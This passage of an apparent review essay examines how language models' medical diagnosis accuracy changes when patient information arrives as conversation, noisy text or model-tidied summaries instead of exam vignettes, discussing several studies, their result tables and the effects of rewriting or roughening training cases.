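The last column helps separate the two difficulties. With answer options, GPT-4 lost 19.3 points when a conversation replaced the vignette, and the summary restored 4.2 of them. So the scattered, conversational form explains roughly a fifth of GPT-4's loss. The rest came from facts that never emerged, or emerged in vaguer words than the vignette's. Without answer options, the summary restored only 0.8 of the 22.2 points lost, which could be chance. The conversational form mattered more for Mistral with options, where the summary restored about two-fifths of the loss.

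Johri and colleagues suspected that models struggle with conversations because their training data contains mostly vignette-like examples. The gains from summarizing fit that idea, but they are small compared with the losses from missing facts.

Some of those facts were hard for the model to get. Its instructions said to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but didn't mention examination findings or test results, which exam questions often include. In one of the paper's examples, the vignette describes blisters that stayed intact when touched lightly but broke under more pressure. A doctor learns that by pressing on them, and a patient who reports "a rash with blisters" may not know it. The drop from vignette to conversation therefore reflects how the test was set up as well as how capable the models are.

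Memorization could also have raised the vignette scores. A model trained on an exam question would recognize it more easily in its original wording than in a patient's answers. A check found no overlap with GPT-4's training data, but Johri and colleagues say they don't know how much overlap such a check would miss.

All four models are now obsolete. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April 2026 study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where the MIMIC records come from, that tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right for 67 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for physicians. The study had only 76 patients, so the difference is about nine people and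 may be partly due to chance. Still, the model at least kept up with doctors on hospital records, which means it handled raw text far better than Hager's models did.

But the model in that study read what nurses and doctors had written. They had already decided what to ask the patient and translated the answers into medical language. A model that talks to the patient directly has to do that work itself.

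### Microsoft's simulated patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to build a harder test of asking for information. The doctor or model starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to stop. A "gatekeeper", a language model that has the full published case, releases a finding only if asked for it. The staged vignettes that Rao and colleagues used instead gave the model new findings whether or not it would have looked for them.

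In early trials, many requests concerned tests that the published case didn't mention. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", so the player could tell that the real doctors had not pursued that line of testing. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

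Reviewing replies one at a time can't rule out a subtler kind of outcome leakage. The gatekeeper has the diagnosis and may invent test results that always agree with it, while real results are sometimes misleading. Suppose 30 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 77 percent. If the gatekeeper's invented results always agree with the diagnosis, the probability is 100 percent, even though each result looks normal on its own. Doctors and models both receive these invented results, so the leak would affect their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

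The gatekeeper hides much of the hindsight found in published cases. Nori and colleagues write that it removes this hindsight, but someone who knew the diagnosis still wrote the opening summary. One summary describes a man with fever and failing lungs, and includes that he was in Argentina and that red cells made up 56.9 percent of his blood volume. An emergency doctor would have dozens of such facts and no one to pick out those two.

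The 2025 results suggest that newer models are much better at this task. On its own, GPT-4o scored 49.3 percent, while o3, a reasoning model released about a year later, scored 78.6 percent. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five roles, including a skeptic who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and a steward who vetoes poor-value tests. With o3, it scored 79.9 percent, hardly more than o3 alone, but it reduced the cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. We can't tell from the scores whether o3 asked better questions than GPT-4o or knew more medicine. Giving both models the complete cases would help settle that.

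Physicians scored 20 percent in the 2025 version. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the test denied physicians textbooks and colleagues, and that it included only 21 generalists. In the version published in *Science* in October 2026, physicians could use reference materials and scored 36 percent, while MAI-DxO scored 83 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) points out that specialists, who would normally handle such cases, did not take part.

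The 2026 study also used more ordinary cases, drawn from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of de-identified emergency-department records. MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on them and physicians 47 percent. This partly answers the objection that published cases are rare and polished. But the patients were still simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish what would happen to real patients. A hospital study is planned.

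The gatekeeper in the 2025 design also answers in clinical language, so the design tests how well a model asks questions but not whether it can understand how patients talk. A patient might say "my legs are killing me" where the gatekeeper would report muscle pain.

### Changing only the wording

Other experiments keep the facts but damage the text. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model trained on medical text, in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. The models judged the emotional tone of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and two of them also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typing errors, swapped words for similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease") or deleted words.

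Performance improved or stayed within 5 percent of the original in 151 of 270 reported comparisons. Each set of answers was scored on three or four measures, so the 270 comparisons cover only 72 distinct combinations of model, task and damage.

| Damage | Improved | Within 5% of the original | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
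| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words was clearly the most harmful change, and the only one that ever lowered a model's score by more than half. We would expect this from the distinction between wording and missing facts, since a reader can usually work out "diabtes" but can't recover a deleted word. Even the lowest level of damage affected about a tenth of the text. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 14 percent of health searches contain any typing error, so most real messages would be much cleaner than these altered texts.

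The improvements are less reassuring than they sound, because losing information can raise a model's score. For one abstract about gallbladder cancer, the correct answer was digestive disease. The model first classified it as a tumor, which is reasonable but counted as wrong. When the researchers damaged words such as "cancer", the model could no longer read the most important fact in the text, so it switched to digestive disease and was marked correct.

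Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, found a similar contrast when they gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from the licensing exam, without answer options. The model got 59.9 percent right. Adding a sentence that expressed urgency and anxiety lowered its accuracy to 58.7 percent, and rewriting the question in the first person lowered it to 59.6 percent. Removing test results and vital signs lowered it to 51.3 percent, and removing the history of symptoms lowered it to 38.0 percent.

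After the anxious sentence, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points, but 13.6 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About 7.4 percent must have got worse and 6.2 percent better. Some answers would have changed even if Li and colleagues had repeated the original question, because the model's settings allowed some randomness. But the changes still matter to a patient who gets a different diagnosis after sounding worried, even if average accuracy is stable.

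A patient's mistaken belief about the diagnosis affected accuracy much more than tone did. When the question included one, accuracy fell to 49.2 percent. Patients often mention such beliefs, but a vignette writer would usually leave them out.

Small changes can also push decisions in one direction. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) found that adding typing errors, extra spaces and hesitant or dramatic wording to patients' messages made models more likely to advise them to look after themselves at home. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study of real emergency records from two American hospitals. Researchers paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked models which to see first. Adding one stigmatizing detail to a record moved some of the patients who later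 got worse down the queue.

### Tidying the patient's message

If a model does better on tidy text, a developer could have another model tidy each raw input first. In the effusion example, this would mean deleting "possible" from every new report, as the rewriter did in training. D would fall to zero and the conditional shift would disappear, because the model would be reading the same kind of text it learned from. But even without the mismatch, its accuracy would be 83.2 percent, when it could have been 87.2 percent.

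The approach works well when the rewriting loses nothing that matters, as when Nestor and colleagues grouped item numbers that meant the same thing. Free text is harder to convert without losing something that matters.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of tidying, which they call neutralization, on 2,697 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each message as a short third-person case description, removing emotion, chatter and unrelated personal details. A check then compared the new text with a list of facts extracted from the original message. The example below shows how neutralization might change a message from the Bakersfield patient (both texts are invented).

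> im so scared. 9 days of cough and fever, legs and back killing me, urgent care antibiotic did nothing. I pick grapes outside Bakersfield and cant keep missing work. is this flu?? do i need the ER

> A patient has had nine days of cough and fever with leg and back pain, without improvement on an antibiotic. The patient wonders if this is influenza. What is the most likely diagnosis?

The instructions list a person's job among the details that are usually irrelevant, although they also tell the model to be cautious about removing anything. A rewriter who overlooked that caution would delete the patient's vineyard work, the best clue to valley fever. The instructions also require every message to end with the same question about the most likely diagnosis, which replaces the patient's question about whether to go to hospital.

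To score the answers, Li and colleagues had three stronger models list the plausible diagnoses for each patient, then mark those that were highly likely and those too dangerous to miss. A diagnosis counted if at least two of the three models included it. They used these measures:

plausibility = suggested diagnoses that are plausible ÷ all suggested diagnoses

coverage = highly likely (or dangerous) diagnoses that the answer mentions ÷ all diagnoses marked that way

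The table shows the results for raw messages, then for neutralized ones. The final row is for the doctors who originally replied to the raw messages.

| | Plausibility (%) | Coverage of highly likely (%) | Coverage of dangerous (%) | Diagnoses per answer | Answers admitting uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4 → 86.6 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 32.6 → 26.6 | 4.5 → 3.8 | 63.9 → 14.6 |
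| GPT-5-mini | 78.1 → 87.9 | 74.3 → 50.8 | 44.3 → 25.3 | 7.5 → 3.4 | 94.6 → 22.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 → 84.2 | 67.9 → 54.5 | 34.0 → 28.5 | 4.6 → 3.6 | 59.2 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.1 → 86.5 | 65.5 → 50.1 | 33.3 → 26.2 | 4.6 → 3.5 | 67.7 → 14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 → 82.9 | 65.2 → 47.0 | 27.4 → 24.9 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 68.3 → 22.8 |
| Doctors | 83.4 | 41.3 | 16.7 | 2.2 | 45.3 |

For four of the five models, neutralization raised plausibility by about two points but lowered coverage of the most likely diagnoses by 13 to 18 points. GPT-5-mini changed the most. It stopped giving very long lists, which raised its plausibility by almost ten points but nearly halved its coverage of dangerous diseases.

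Li and colleagues don't call either version better, but note that the shorter lists look more like the doctors'. That resemblance isn't necessarily good, because the doctors were writing brief online replies that mentioned only a sixth of the dangerous diagnoses. A short list may suit a doctor who will examine the patient next, but an anxious person at home may need to hear about the one disease that needs urgent care.

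The wording of the final question could explain much of the change, since someone who asks for the most likely diagnosis is asking for a short answer. When Li and colleagues neutralized only parts of each message, removing guesses and irrelevant details had little effect, while changing the tone or the structure of the request had more. A fairer test would put the same question at the end of the raw messages. But the question may not explain the whole change. The reference lists usually had one to three highly likely diagnoses, and answers averaged three or four diagnoses, which is enough to include them, though many individual answers could have had only one.

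Neutralization also made the models sound more certain. GPT-4.1-mini expressed uncertainty in 63.9 percent of its answers to raw messages and 14.6 percent of its answers to neutralized ones. The share of its diagnoses that relied on patient details the message didn't support rose from 38.8 to 76.7 percent. Li and colleagues describe this as "more cautious and abstracted model behavior", but expressing uncertainty less often and relying more often on unsupported details seem to show less caution. Models may treat a tidy case description as if it already contained everything relevant.

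The scoring can also miss omissions, because the reference diagnoses and the check on the neutralized text both relied on the same list of extracted facts. If the extraction missed the vineyard, the neutralized message could omit it and still pass, and the reference list would probably omit valley fever. Two clinicians reviewed the reference lists for 50 messages and agreed that 20 percent of the lists were missing at least one dangerous diagnosis.

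A developer can avoid the loss by giving the model both texts. The tidy version helps the model find the main facts, and the original still contains the hedge, the job and the question about the emergency room. An ideal reader would do at least as well with both texts as with the original alone, but a real model might rely too heavily on the tidy version, so the developer would have to test for this.

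### Making the training cases messier

Alternatively, the developer could leave raw inputs alone and make the training cases more like them. Adding typing errors, abbreviations and digressions gives a model practice with unfamiliar text and requires no new labelled cases. But the program that adds them has no information about the patients, so it can't restore what an earlier rewrite removed.

In the effusion example, 600 rewritten reports contain the word "effusion". Suppose a program inserts "possible" into 200 of them at random to imitate how radiologists write. About 147 of those 200 patients have an effusion, so the model learns that "possible effusion" means a 73 percent chance, when the true figure in raw reports is 40 percent. The phrase now appears in the training data, which fixes the covariate shift. But the conditional shift remains, so the model will treat every patient whose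 report contains the phrase and score 83.2 percent on raw reports.

Raw cases with known outcomes can fix both. A sample of 500 raw reports would include about 100 with "possible effusion". The chance that most of those 100 patients have an effusion is less than 2 percent, so a model trained on the sample would almost certainly learn not to treat patients with that wording, which brings its accuracy to 87.2 percent. The developer wouldn't need to replace the whole training set, but would need to give the raw reports more weight than the rewritten ones wherever the two disagree. If the model pooled them, the 600 rewritten reports would still lower its estimate for the plain word "effusion".

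Real notes contain many rarer phrases. If radiologists used a particular hedge in one of every 1,000 reports, a developer would need about 100,000 raw reports to collect 100 examples. Rewritten or generated cases can provide enough examples of such phrases when raw data can't, as rephrased notes did for rare diagnosis codes. The developer should save some of the raw cases for testing, because the examples used to correct a model's training can't also show whether the correction worked.
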